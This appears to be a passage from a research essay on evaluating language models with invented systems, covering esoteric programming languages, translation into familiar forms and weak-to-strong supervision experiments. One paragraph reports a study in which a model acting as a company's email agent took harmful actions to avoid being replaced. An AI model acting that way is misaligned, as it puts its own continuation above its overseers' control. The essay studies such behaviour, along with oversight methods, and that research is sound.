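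Tokenisation can also make invented words easier for models to handle. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that models often did better on letter-level tasks, such as counting characters, with random strings than with English words. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9. Gemma4-31B, whose tokeniser splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared", counted 11 letters in the word instead of 10. The advantage for random strings remained when the study compared inputs with the same number of tokens, but those strings would usually have been shorter than the English words. A rule such as "use *kar-* before a vowel" could therefore be easier to apply to invented words than to English ones, which would hide some of the new language's difficulty.

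*Say Anything but This* (2026) describes an odder failure, in which a model that should change a word outputs different tokens that spell the same word. A grader who sees only the text would conclude that the model ignored the rule.

The simplest precaution is to choose invented words that take about as many tokens as the words they replace. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) built its nonsense words from short tokens in each model's vocabulary. It also tried putting spaces between letters, much as Khouja and colleagues did with Aya. Models use different tokenisers, so a word list that suits one may not suit another.

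### Added length and counting

Irrelevant facts in a prompt can lower a model's score more than unfamiliar labels do. Tang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to work out the rules behind a family tree from its facts, with labels like "r1" in place of the ordinary names. It got 7% of the rules right when the prompt listed all the facts, and 68% when the prompt listed only the relevant ones. Restoring the ordinary names with all the facts still listed raised the score only to 25%. But selecting the relevant facts also reveals which facts belong together, so not all of the improvement comes from the shorter prompt.

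The number of steps matters too, and it was at the centre of a dispute about analogies. A typical problem is:

a b c d → a b c e; i j k l → ?

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", most people say that "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter moves on by one. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on many problems like this. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing its training data, so they tried a scrambled alphabet. In that alphabet, "b f z t n" and "p d i c s" are runs of neighbouring letters, so if "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" should become "p d i s". GPT-3 did much worse than people on these scrambled problems.

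Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test more systematically, using 28 alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell, most sharply with symbols. Both people and models did badly on harder problems, so the difference was smaller. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' reasoning was much less robust than people's.

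Webb and colleagues replied that the models' real difficulty was counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at finding positions in a list. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people, significantly better than it did without code. Even with code available, it got 9 out of 10 wrong when the problem was to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. In those cases it hadn't used code to measure the gap, and treated the next letter as the right one.

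Lewis and Mitchell answered that these problems can be solved by seeing which letter comes next, without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. They had also checked that the models could do this. In the altered alphabets, GPT-4 gave the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time.

This objection is good where the letters are next to each other, but a whole analogy takes several lookups, which is harder than doing one. The experiment with code doesn't settle the matter either, because it changed more than GPT-4's ability to count. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer. With code, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length, and this alone may have raised its score. A version with written reasoning but no code would have separated the effect of the reasoning from that of the code.

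*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) comes close to supplying it. Long, Xu and Parhi gave five newer models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each, and do not describe any code tool.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
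| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with adjacent letters even at low reasoning effort. An unfamiliar alphabet is evidently no obstacle to a model that can work through the steps, so the 2023 results are better evidence about models that had to answer at once than about language models in general. GLM-5.3's score halved when the problems skipped a letter, but the alphabet was equally unfamiliar in both kinds of problem, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. People scored 51.5% on the problems that skip a letter in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues.

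However, GPT-5.4 may have succeeded partly by relying on memory. Long and colleagues used a single alphabet from a test whose main problem set has been public since 2023. Repeating the experiment with a new alphabet would be easy.

### Plain unfamiliarity

People also find strange material harder. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) notes that people reason more reliably when a problem's content supports the correct inference. A model that does worse on an invented system may therefore have the same weakness, and was not necessarily relying on stored answers before. Testing people who know nothing about the topic gives some idea of how much strangeness lowers performance, as it did for *LingOly-TOO*.

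An experimenter can also compare meaningless labels with misleading ones, since only misleading labels should bias a model towards a particular wrong answer. In the family trees, ChatGPT scored 53.7% with meaningless labels and 48.9% with misleading ones, which suggests a small bias. Tang and colleagues conclude that models do even worse when the rules conflict with common sense than when the labels mean nothing, but GPT-4's scores of 67.6% with meaningless labels and 73.4% with misleading ones don't fit this. Losing familiar words seems to have lowered GPT-4's score more than misleading words did.

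Difficulty caused by strangeness should also shrink with practice, just as worked examples removed much of GPT-4's difficulty with base-nine addition. If a gap remains, the cause could still be something as simple as invented names, as in *SynthWorlds*. The best control is a second system that looks just as strange but follows ordinary conventions, like the version of the Orsel ferry rules in which older passengers get a discount.

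### A checklist

The table lists the checks in a practical order. The first five apply to any score above guessing, and the rest apply to a score lower than the one on an ordinary version of the task. Even a low score can include some answers from memory, so starting at the top is worthwhile in either case.

| Check | If the score stays about the same | If the score changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove all the teaching material | Memory, background knowledge or the format supplies the answers | A fall to guessing level means the model needs the material; a smaller fall means it needs only some of it |
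| 2. Write new items with a new key or vocabulary | Memory of the old items is unlikely | A fall suggests that the model remembered them |
| 3. Delete the rule or example that each question needs, and score only those questions | The model knows the answers or can infer them from what remains | A fall means the answers depended on what is missing |
| 4. Change a rule so that the right answer changes | The model follows the new rule | A fall with many answers that fit the old rule or real life points to a prior |
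| 5. Shuffle the options and move any blanks | The format gives little help | A fall means the format was helping |
| 6. Ask for one step with one rule | The model can't find or understand the rule | A rise means the trouble lies in combining steps |
| 7. Match the number of tokens to the ordinary version | Tokenisation is not the main problem | A rise means awkward tokens were lowering the score |
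| 8. Cut irrelevant material, then separately allow written reasoning or code | Length and counting are not the main problem | A rise shows which of these was holding the model back |
| 9. Make the rules agree with ordinary practice but keep them looking just as strange | Unfamiliarity or general difficulty is the likelier cause | A rise means the model's prior was getting in the way |

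## Detecting translation back into familiar forms

A model can pass all of these checks even if it converts the problem into a familiar form, solves it there and converts the answer back. For example, it can add 35 and 46 in base nine without ever carrying at nine. It converts them to 32 and 42 in base ten, adds those to get 74, and converts 74, which is eight nines and two, to 82 in base nine.

For a problem *x*, the whole procedure is:

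answer = *d*(*s*(*e*(*x*)))

Here *e* converts the problem into the familiar system, *s* solves it and *d* converts the answer back. The model has to get *e* and *d* from the test material, but *s* may come entirely from pretraining.

Translating an invented system back into a familiar one works whenever the two have the same structure, meaning that a one-to-one mapping between their terms turns every rule of one into a rule of the other. An easy case is undoing the word swaps in Wu and colleagues' logic task, such as "headphones" for "dogs". Using knowledge of English to break a letter cipher is similar.

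An exact conversion into a familiar form gives the right answer to every question, so the answers alone can't reveal that the model converted. The experimenter has to look for mistakes in the conversion, take away the means of converting, or examine how the model reached its answer.

### The case of esoteric programming languages

Brainfuck is a deliberately strange programming language with eight one-character commands. They act on a long row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The language has no variables. Where a Python programmer writes `b = b + a`, a Brainfuck programmer might write `[->+<]`. As long as the current cell isn't zero, this loop subtracts one from it, moves right, adds one there and moves back.

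*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, such as adding two integers or counting primes, in Brainfuck and four other languages. Befunge-98 programs run in four directions across a grid, Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda has functions but no variables. In March 2026, models that scored 85% to 95% on standard coding tests solved between 0% and 11% of these problems, depending on the language and the style of prompt. They solved none above the easiest of four difficulty levels. GPT-5.2 had the best result, 11.2% on Befunge-98, which it reached by revising its programs after seeing their errors. Sharma and Chopra put the score on equivalent Python problems at 100%.

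In *EsoLang-Bench*, adding three worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve scores (p = 0.505). *EsoLang-Bench* concludes in a conference abstract that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. The low scores are weak evidence for this. In 12 of the 25 pairings of model and language, the score was zero both with and without examples, so the test could hardly detect a benefit. With examples, GPT-5.2's score on Befunge-98 rose from 2.5% to 8.8%.

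*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that putting verified solutions to similar problems in the prompt did raise accuracy on a language called Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth is a condensed relative of Python, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing which symbol stands for which familiar command.

The June follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave the same problems to six coding agents, which can edit files and run commands over many steps. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent had a short reference guide to the language, could run its programs without limit, and had three attempts at each problem's hidden tests. It worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse its files. The table gives the percentage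 of problems solved. The first row shows the best March scores for models without tools.

| | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best without tools, March | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3 | 13.8 | 88.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
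| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems. When Sharma and colleagues repeated a session, the scores never varied by more than two problems. The same six agents all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real Python software, so they differ little on familiar work.

Tools alone can't explain the rise since March. The March tests also included two agents with an interpreter, Codex and Claude Code, which solved only 13.8% and 12.5% of the Brainfuck problems. The June tests used newer models and different rules for attempts.

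On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it themselves, a strategy Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. The prompt did not suggest this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first four Brainfuck programs by hand, but the fourth, which had to add two integers, failed. It then wrote a Python library that kept track of the memory cells and printed the commands for each operation. If *a* is in cell 2 and *b* in cell 7, for instance, such a library can work out that the loop needs five moves each way and print `[->>>>>+<<<<<]`. The generated program passed and was 24,500 bytes long, compared with 1,884 bytes for the failed one. Opus kept using the library for later problems.

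Sharma and colleagues then barred the two best agents from writing programs to generate their code. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems solved to 29, and Opus fell from 64 to 27. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98. Using Python in particular mattered little. When the agents had to write their generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

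What happened with Whitespace is less clear. In an online summary of the study, Sharma and colleagues say that the agents solved Whitespace without building a generator and that the ban barely affected them. But an appendix to the paper describes an 84-line generator, written before the first Whitespace problem and used from then on.

### How the researchers' interpretation changed

In March, Sharma and Chopra argued that success on their benchmark "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer", because nobody had a reason to train models on such languages. In June, they and Thorat treated high scores as evidence that an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar tool, and said they were not claiming that the languages were new to the models.

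The later position is easier to defend, because these languages are rare in training text but not absent. Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files in a large collection of public code, and one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. The March paper's own chart shows between about 100 and 2,000 public repositories for each language. That could easily be enough for a model to learn Brainfuck's eight commands.

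The June results also weaken the original comparison with Python. Sharma and Chopra had argued that a problem requires identical reasoning in both languages, so any difference in scores must come from the training data. But adding two integers takes one line of Python, whereas Opus's working Brainfuck program was 24,500 bytes long. A low Brainfuck score may therefore reflect how long and fragile the programs are as much as how rare the language is.

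### When translation counts as understanding

There is a good case that writing generators is a real way of understanding Brainfuck. People also approach new systems through familiar ones. Beginners in a foreign language often translate into their own, and most programmers write in languages that a compiler converts for the machine. Opus also had to know Brainfuck accurately to write its library, since a mistake about what a command does would have produced failing programs.

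Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a written description of the strategy, then added working code for building generators, but no solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with the description alone, and 64 with the code added. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7.

Building the converter was evidently the hard part. An agent that already has one can score well with much less knowledge of Brainfuck. Sonnet with the borrowed code and Opus without it each solved 64 problems, but only Opus had shown that it could work out the conversion.

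Translation can bring back the prior that the test was meant to remove. The 80 problems are standard exercises, and an agent working in Python can use what it learned about them in pretraining. In one recorded session, Opus had to find the least common multiple of two numbers. It recalled the usual formula, which uses their greatest common divisor, and then looked for a way to fit it into Brainfuck's memory cells.

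Whether translation is acceptable depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If a company wants to know whether an agent can work with its private configuration language, translation is as good as any other method, and banning it would make the test less realistic. The same is true when testing whether a model can apply a fictional rulebook correctly.

Translation defeats the purpose of testing how a model performs when nothing in its training resembles the task. When a model translates, a high score shows that it can find a familiar equivalent and convert to it accurately, but gives little reason to expect success on a task that has no such equivalent.

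The form the model translates into also matters. A model could turn the Orsel ferry fares into a short Python program without bringing in any beliefs about ferries, because the program works equally well whether older passengers pay double or half. A model that treats the fares as an ordinary ferry tariff is likely to apply the usual discount for older people. An experimenter who only wants to remove expectations about content can therefore allow translation into code or logic, but not into the real practice that the invented one resembles.

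### Ways to detect or limit translation

One approach is to write rules that don't resemble anything familiar. The extreme case is a random table. If an invented operation combines two of five symbols into one, its table has 25 entries with five possible values each. There are 5²⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, such tables, and hardly any match a known kind of arithmetic. But a random table doesn't test understanding, because the model only has to look up the right entry. Rules with a pattern are a better test, but they are also more likely to match something the model learned in pretraining.

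The designer may also overlook a counterpart. Suppose an invented language uses *dorl* for a mother's brother and *fesh* for a father's brother. Latin makes the same distinction, with *avunculus* and *patruus*, and a model trained on the web has probably seen both words. An English-speaking designer might think the distinction is new because English uses "uncle" for both.

Sharma and colleagues suggest building an entirely new programming language for future tests. This would rule out earlier exposure but wouldn't prevent translation. If the new language can express any computation that Python can, an agent can write a generator for it too.

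A second approach is to ask questions whose answers would be different in the nearest familiar system. Suppose *dorl* means a mother's brother but not a father's brother. If Ana's mother's brother is Ivo and her father's brother is Tam, then her *dorl* is Ivo. A model that has translated *dorl* as "uncle" has to guess between the two men, and over many such questions it will be wrong about half the time.

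This test catches only inexact translation. A model that translates *dorl* as "uncle on the mother's side" will make no mistakes, though it has arguably learned the word. The experimenter also has to guess which familiar system the model will use, because questions about uncles won't expose a mistaken analogy of another kind.

Even a question that distinguishes between the two systems may not show how the model reached its answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' drawing tasks, a model had to write code that drew an object upside down. It also had to include a straight line at the top of the canvas, so that a line at the bottom of the finished picture would show that it had understood the instruction. But a model could pass this check by drawing everything the usual way up and then turning the whole picture over with one command, so Wu and colleagues banned functions such as "rotate".

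Limiting an agent's tools is the most direct way to prevent translation, but it is hard to prevent all translation without also hindering other work. The JavaScript and Rust results show that a ban on Python alone would have achieved very little. To block every route, Sharma and colleagues removed the agents' access to the command line, told them to write the code directly and warned that a submission would fail if the workspace contained a generator. Agents can also use the command line for other purposes, such as writing scripts to test their programs, so the loss of those uses may explain some of the drop from 79 problems to 29.

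The ban also meant the agents had to track every memory cell without help, which is hard even for someone who knows the language well. A useful control would impose the same ban on an equally long and fiddly task in a familiar low-level language. If scores fell just as much there, unfamiliarity would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

A ban on tools also cannot stop a model from translating in its own reasoning. GPT-5.4 could have planned each solution in Python and then converted it without tools, so it may have solved some of the remaining 29 problems by translating. A model needs no tool to undo a simple substitution like "headphones" for "dogs", so a ban would not prevent that either.

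The last approach is to inspect the model's work, which is easiest when the model leaves files behind as it translates. Sharma and colleagues could identify the generators from the saved files and the length of the submitted programs, without interpreting the agents' thinking. When a model answers in a single reply, the experimenter can inspect only its written reasoning, where the model may name a familiar system, restate the problem in that system's terms or convert the answer back at the end. Written reasoning of this kind showed models mistaking the new games in ARC-AGI-3 for Tetris and Breakout.

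A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of whether it translated a problem back into a familiar form. Some developers hide the reasoning, and a model may make an easy conversion without writing it down. Mentioning a familiar system doesn't prove translation either, because the model may only be pointing out how the new one differs. Telling a model not to translate may change what it writes without stopping the translation.

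A model's written reasoning is stronger evidence of translation when its answers are consistent with it. Suppose a model writes that a *dorl* is an uncle. If it then often gives the wrong answer, Tam, the note and the mistakes together suggest that it translated the word carelessly. But "uncle" was probably just shorthand if the model always gives the right answer, Ivo.

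## Testing whether a model follows intent beyond its supervisor's competence

When a supervisor mislabels the part of a task it can't judge, a model trained on its labels may copy the mistakes or do what the supervisor meant. An invented system lets an experimenter test which it does, without leakage from pretraining. But Burns and colleagues expected weak supervision to work by drawing out what the strong model has already learned. If the model has learned nothing about the system, there is nothing to draw out, so removing the prior may also remove the effect.

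EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI's explanation resembles Bayes' rule:

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(labels | rule) × P(rule)

The labels come from the supervisor, so a rule that includes the supervisor's mistakes fits them best. The student can learn the true rule only if its prior favors that rule enough to outweigh the worse fit. A student pretrained on the web has a strong prior for the real meaning of "positive review" over a small model's crude shortcuts, but it has no such prior for one invented rule over another. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a similar theoretical account, in which the student gets easy features from the supervisor and relies on its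 own pretraining for hard ones.

### When the effect appears during pretraining

The best evidence on how much a student needs to know beforehand comes from a May 2026 study by Yao and colleagues. The students were published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining: 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. Each student learned from 4,000 weak labels to predict which of two chatbot replies was more helpful, or which was more harmless.

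For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, students did no better than their supervisor. Their accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. OLMo showed the same overall pattern. Pythia's early checkpoints are very close together, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of its pretraining. The effect needs some pretraining but began to appear long before the end.

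These curves alone don't show that a student must already know something about the task, because an early checkpoint is bad at everything, including reading English. Yao and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect helpfulness or harmlessness from each checkpoint's internal representations. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for 90% of the variation in the students' scores over the first 50 checkpoints, while ordinary prediction loss accounted for 26%. For OLMo on helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 45%. The Pythia result is good evidence that a grasp of the relevant concept matters, but the OLMo result could equally reflect general ability.

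Their mathematical model includes the relevance of pretraining explicitly. Pretraining finds a main direction *v* in the data, the right answers depend on a direction *t*, and both have length 1. The match between them is:

ρ = |*v* · *t*|

ρ is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. In simulations with a short period of fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor only when ρ passed a threshold. Even at 0.4, a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it when the learning rate was right. The model is very simplified, since it represents all of pretraining with a standard statistical method for finding the main pattern in data. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge other theoretical work in which students beat their supervisors with no pretraining at all, under special assumptions.

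A model that has never seen an invented customs code has still learned English and been trained on a lot of real law, so its ρ for the code is presumably above zero, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

Results from a single checkpoint may also mislead. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that models switch repeatedly between matching shallow patterns and generalising, even after trillions of tokens. Larger models and longer training make generalising more frequent, but the last checkpoint isn't always the best.

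### Teaching the system before the weak labels

One solution is to teach the strong student model the missing knowledge first. The experimenter fine-tunes it on the invented system, then on a weak supervisor's labels. Those labels can now elicit knowledge the student already has, and the experimenter knows exactly what the student learned about the system and where it learned it.

Parts of this two-stage design have worked before. Burns and colleagues found that students learned more from weak labels if they first trained on unlabelled text related to the task. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this to support the idea that a student corrects its supervisor more easily when the intended concept is already prominent in the model. Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling model the same extra training in their reward-modelling test. The ceiling model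 in a two-stage experiment also needs the first stage, because without it the model would score too low and inflate the PGR.

The closest precedent is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents gave affordability as the reason, and the second's gave a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. On new subjects such as art and transport, the first copy preferred cheaper things, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

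They also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which a model working as a company's email agent could do something harmful to avoid being replaced. Training on documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, much more than either stage did alone.

The documents evidently affected what the models learned from the later examples. But the cheese chats fit both explanations, while some weak labels contradict what the student has already learned. A student could therefore pass the cheese test and still learn its supervisor's mistakes.

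The first stage should explain the rules without solved examples of the part the supervisor gets wrong, since those would reintroduce leakage. The experimenter also needs to check, on a separate copy of the student, that it can reason with the rules, because fine-tuned models often can't.

The student must also have something to learn from the labels. If it can already answer every question, it can ignore the supervisor and still score well. One remedy is a prompt that asks the student to sort goods into groups A and B under the customs code, without saying which group is duty-free. The student then needs the supervisor's labels to find out what the letters mean, but can get everything else from the code. A few labels would be enough for that, and more would mostly teach it the supervisor's mistakes.

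### A fictional customs code

The numbers in this example are made up. Under a fictional customs code, goods weighing less than 5 kilos are duty-free and heavier goods are taxed. An exception reverses this for anything packed in wood. Of 1,000 test items, 200 fall under the exception. The supervisor ignores the exception but otherwise makes no mistakes, so it gets only those 200 items wrong and scores 80%. The strong model scores 95% after training on correct labels.

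Suppose that the student scores 92% after training on the supervisor's labels:

PGR = (92 − 80) ÷ (95 − 80) = 0.8

It has 920 items right. If 784 of them are ordinary, the number of exception items it got right is:

920 − 784 = 136 out of 200, or 68%

Copying the supervisor would give 0 out of 200, and guessing would give about 100. The student therefore applied the exception much of the time, although the supervisor mislabelled every training item that called for it.

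The PGR can't show this by itself. Suppose the supervisor also makes careless mistakes on 40 ordinary items, which lowers its score to 76%. A student that avoids those mistakes but copies the supervisor's failure to apply the exception will get 800 items right, for a PGR of (80 − 76) ÷ (95 − 76), or about 0.21. The student would appear modestly successful without ever having applied the exception.

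The table compares three possible students of the original supervisor.

| Student | Ordinary items right, of 800 | Exception items right, of 200 | Total | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the supervisor | 800 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Usually follows the code | 784 | 136 | 92% | 0.8 |
| Applies the exception too widely | 660 | 200 | 86% | 0.4 |

The last student gets every exception item right, perhaps because it reverses the rule for goods in any unusual packaging. The experimenter can detect this by including ordinary items that closely resemble the exceptions, such as goods packed in bamboo.

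A few more training runs would show where the 136 correct answers came from:

- **Weak labels only.** A student that skips the first stage should get almost none of the exception items right. If it gets many, something other than the taught code is supplying the answers.
- **The code only.** The experimenter tells the student what A and B mean and tests it before it sees any weak labels. If it gets 166 exception items right at this point, the supervisor's labels later cost it 30.
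- **A different exception.** The code now reverses the rule for goods packed in straw, but the weak labels stay the same. As with the cheese chats, the student's answers should change with what it read.

A gentler version leaves the exception items out of the weak labels, so the supervisor labels only what it can judge. This easy-to-hard training has worked well on existing tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that fine-tuning on easy questions alone closed 70% to 100% of the gap between no fine-tuning and fine-tuning on hard questions. In chess, however, Burns and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles raised average scores, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Running both versions on the customs code would help show whether a student fails because it can't apply the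 exception or because the wrong labels overrode it.

### Experiments in invented domains

No one appears to have published an experiment in which a strong model learns an invented system and then trains on a weaker model's labels within it. Several studies have tested parts of this design.

The closest test that uses invented languages is in *Oversight of automated research via summarisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It uses 48 generated languages, each with some common grammar rules and a few rare exceptions. Every model got a glossary. When also given 100 translated phrases, Claude Opus 4.8 translated 99% of new phrases exactly right, and Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model, got 40% right. Opus then wrote a short summary of each grammar for Gemma. Gemma scored 43% with the best summaries instead of the phrases, and 50% with both.

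Gemma was better at checking translations than at writing them. Half of the translations it checked were correct, and the other half used the right words but broke one rule. It judged up to 77% of them correctly.

The study shows that current models can serve as a suitable student and supervisor for an invented language. The rare exceptions could be used in the same way as the exception in the customs code. Nobody trained Opus on Gemma's judgments, however, so the study doesn't show whether a strong model would copy a weak one's mistakes.

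Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained models on faulty teaching about a fictional world. They built the world by replacing the people and places in a large network of real facts with invented ones. They then created simulated experts who each held some false beliefs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs stating what the experts believed. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts and their mistakes were independent, a model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it did about as well as a single expert.

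GPT-2 had no prior knowledge of these facts, so elicitation can't explain the gain. The experts made different mistakes but agreed when they were right, so the right answer was usually the most common one. That requires many supervisors. A student of the customs supervisor would see the same mistake every time, so averaging wouldn't remove it.

In a harder test, Abreu and colleagues asked questions that required two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could have answered them. A larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate fact, it got over 60% right. This is closer to going beyond a supervisor's competence, but each expert wrote only true statements, so the model didn't have to overcome any wrong labels.

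*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) uses artificial tasks that are linear functions of 16 numerical features, not language tasks. The models first learned the features from randomly chosen functions, then learned new functions from a weak supervisor's labels. The paper's theory predicts that the student's gain over the supervisor will be about as large as its disagreement with the supervisor's labels, so a student that reproduces those labels perfectly gains nothing.

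In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models made their own training labels for hard problems by combining answers to easier ones. For problems in Bash, a command-line language, 91% of the combined labels were right in the first round, compared with 8% when the model answered the hard problem directly. Nearly all the wrong labels came from a rule for combining the parts that failed whenever a digit had to carry from one part to the next. The model was its own supervisor here, but its carrying error is very similar to the customs supervisor's error, since both supervisors are right on ordinary cases and wrong on one identifiable kind.

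### Missing information and missing ability

The customs supervisor lacks information and could apply the exception if someone told it the rule. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a more realistic case. A chief executive who can't read code supervises a coding agent, which finds a hidden bug that a planned change would expose. The executive sees only the failed logins that follow.

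Other supervisors have the information but can't use it. In the summarisation experiment, Gemma did worse with the full rulebook of an invented language than with Opus's simplified summary. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with either the rulebook or the summary than with the glossary alone. But the summary raised its accuracy at checking translations from 51% to 64%, so a model that is useless as a supervisor for one task can still be slightly useful for another.

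Withholding a rule from the supervisor is easier to control than using a small model that has the whole code, because the experimenter knows in advance which items the supervisor will get wrong. The small model is more like a person facing work that is too hard for them, but its mistakes will be scattered and harder to predict. The experimenter can test whether a supervisor lacks information or ability by giving it the missing rule. If its score rises from 80% to nearly 95%, it lacked information, whereas a score that barely moves means it lacked ability.

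Neither supervisor is a perfect substitute for a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that every way of creating a gap in ability has its own limitations. It notes that giving only the debaters access to a text, as some earlier studies did, limits what an experiment can show about debate as a method of supervision. As its title indicates, a weak model may also respond to good arguments quite differently from the human it stands in for.

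### Random and systematic mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can have very different effects. One might ignore the exception and get 200 items wrong, while another gets 200 items wrong at random. Going back to Bayes' rule, suppose that the student allows for a 20% chance that any label is wrong. Each mislabelled exception item then has a probability of 0.8 if the supervisor's version of the code is the right one, and 0.2 if the full code is. It therefore favours the supervisor's version by a factor of four. After ten such items the factor is:

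4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

A training set of 50 items would typically contain ten exceptions, and the student would need a prior of more than a million to one in favor of the full code to keep preferring it. Random mistakes don't accumulate as evidence in this way, because no simple rule predicts them. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows why consistent mistakes are so much harder for the student to disregard than random ones.

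Burns and colleagues found the same difference when they trained students on sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. Students could far outperform labels with random errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, a pattern that is easy to learn, students quickly learned the errors. In the most extreme test, every prompt included the supervisor's answer, so students could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra training term for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

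In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors. They warn that this may not hold for future models, which will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may be very good at imitating human mistakes. A supervisor that drops one clear exception is easy to imitate, so the customs code would test students under harsher conditions than the original benchmarks did.

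Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in a simplified model, training on a biased supervisor's labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Having the strong model correct the labels first doesn't remove the error either. The theory of Yao and colleagues has a similar minimum error, which grows with the square of the supervisor's bias.

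Extra labels can make the student worse. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that students beat a smaller teacher only when they trained on a limited amount of its output, and matched the teacher when they trained on enough. A student that gets 136 exception items right after 500 labels might get none right after 50,000, so the experimenter should test the exception items at several points in training.

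*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the student's gains to items that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor can use, and a hard one, which it can't. The supervisor labels these items correctly, so the student can learn the hard pattern from them. The customs task has no such items. An experimenter could add some by putting a red stamp on a few of the wooden crates and teaching the supervisor that the stamp reverses the rule. Varying the number of stamped crates would show how much correct guidance a student needs.

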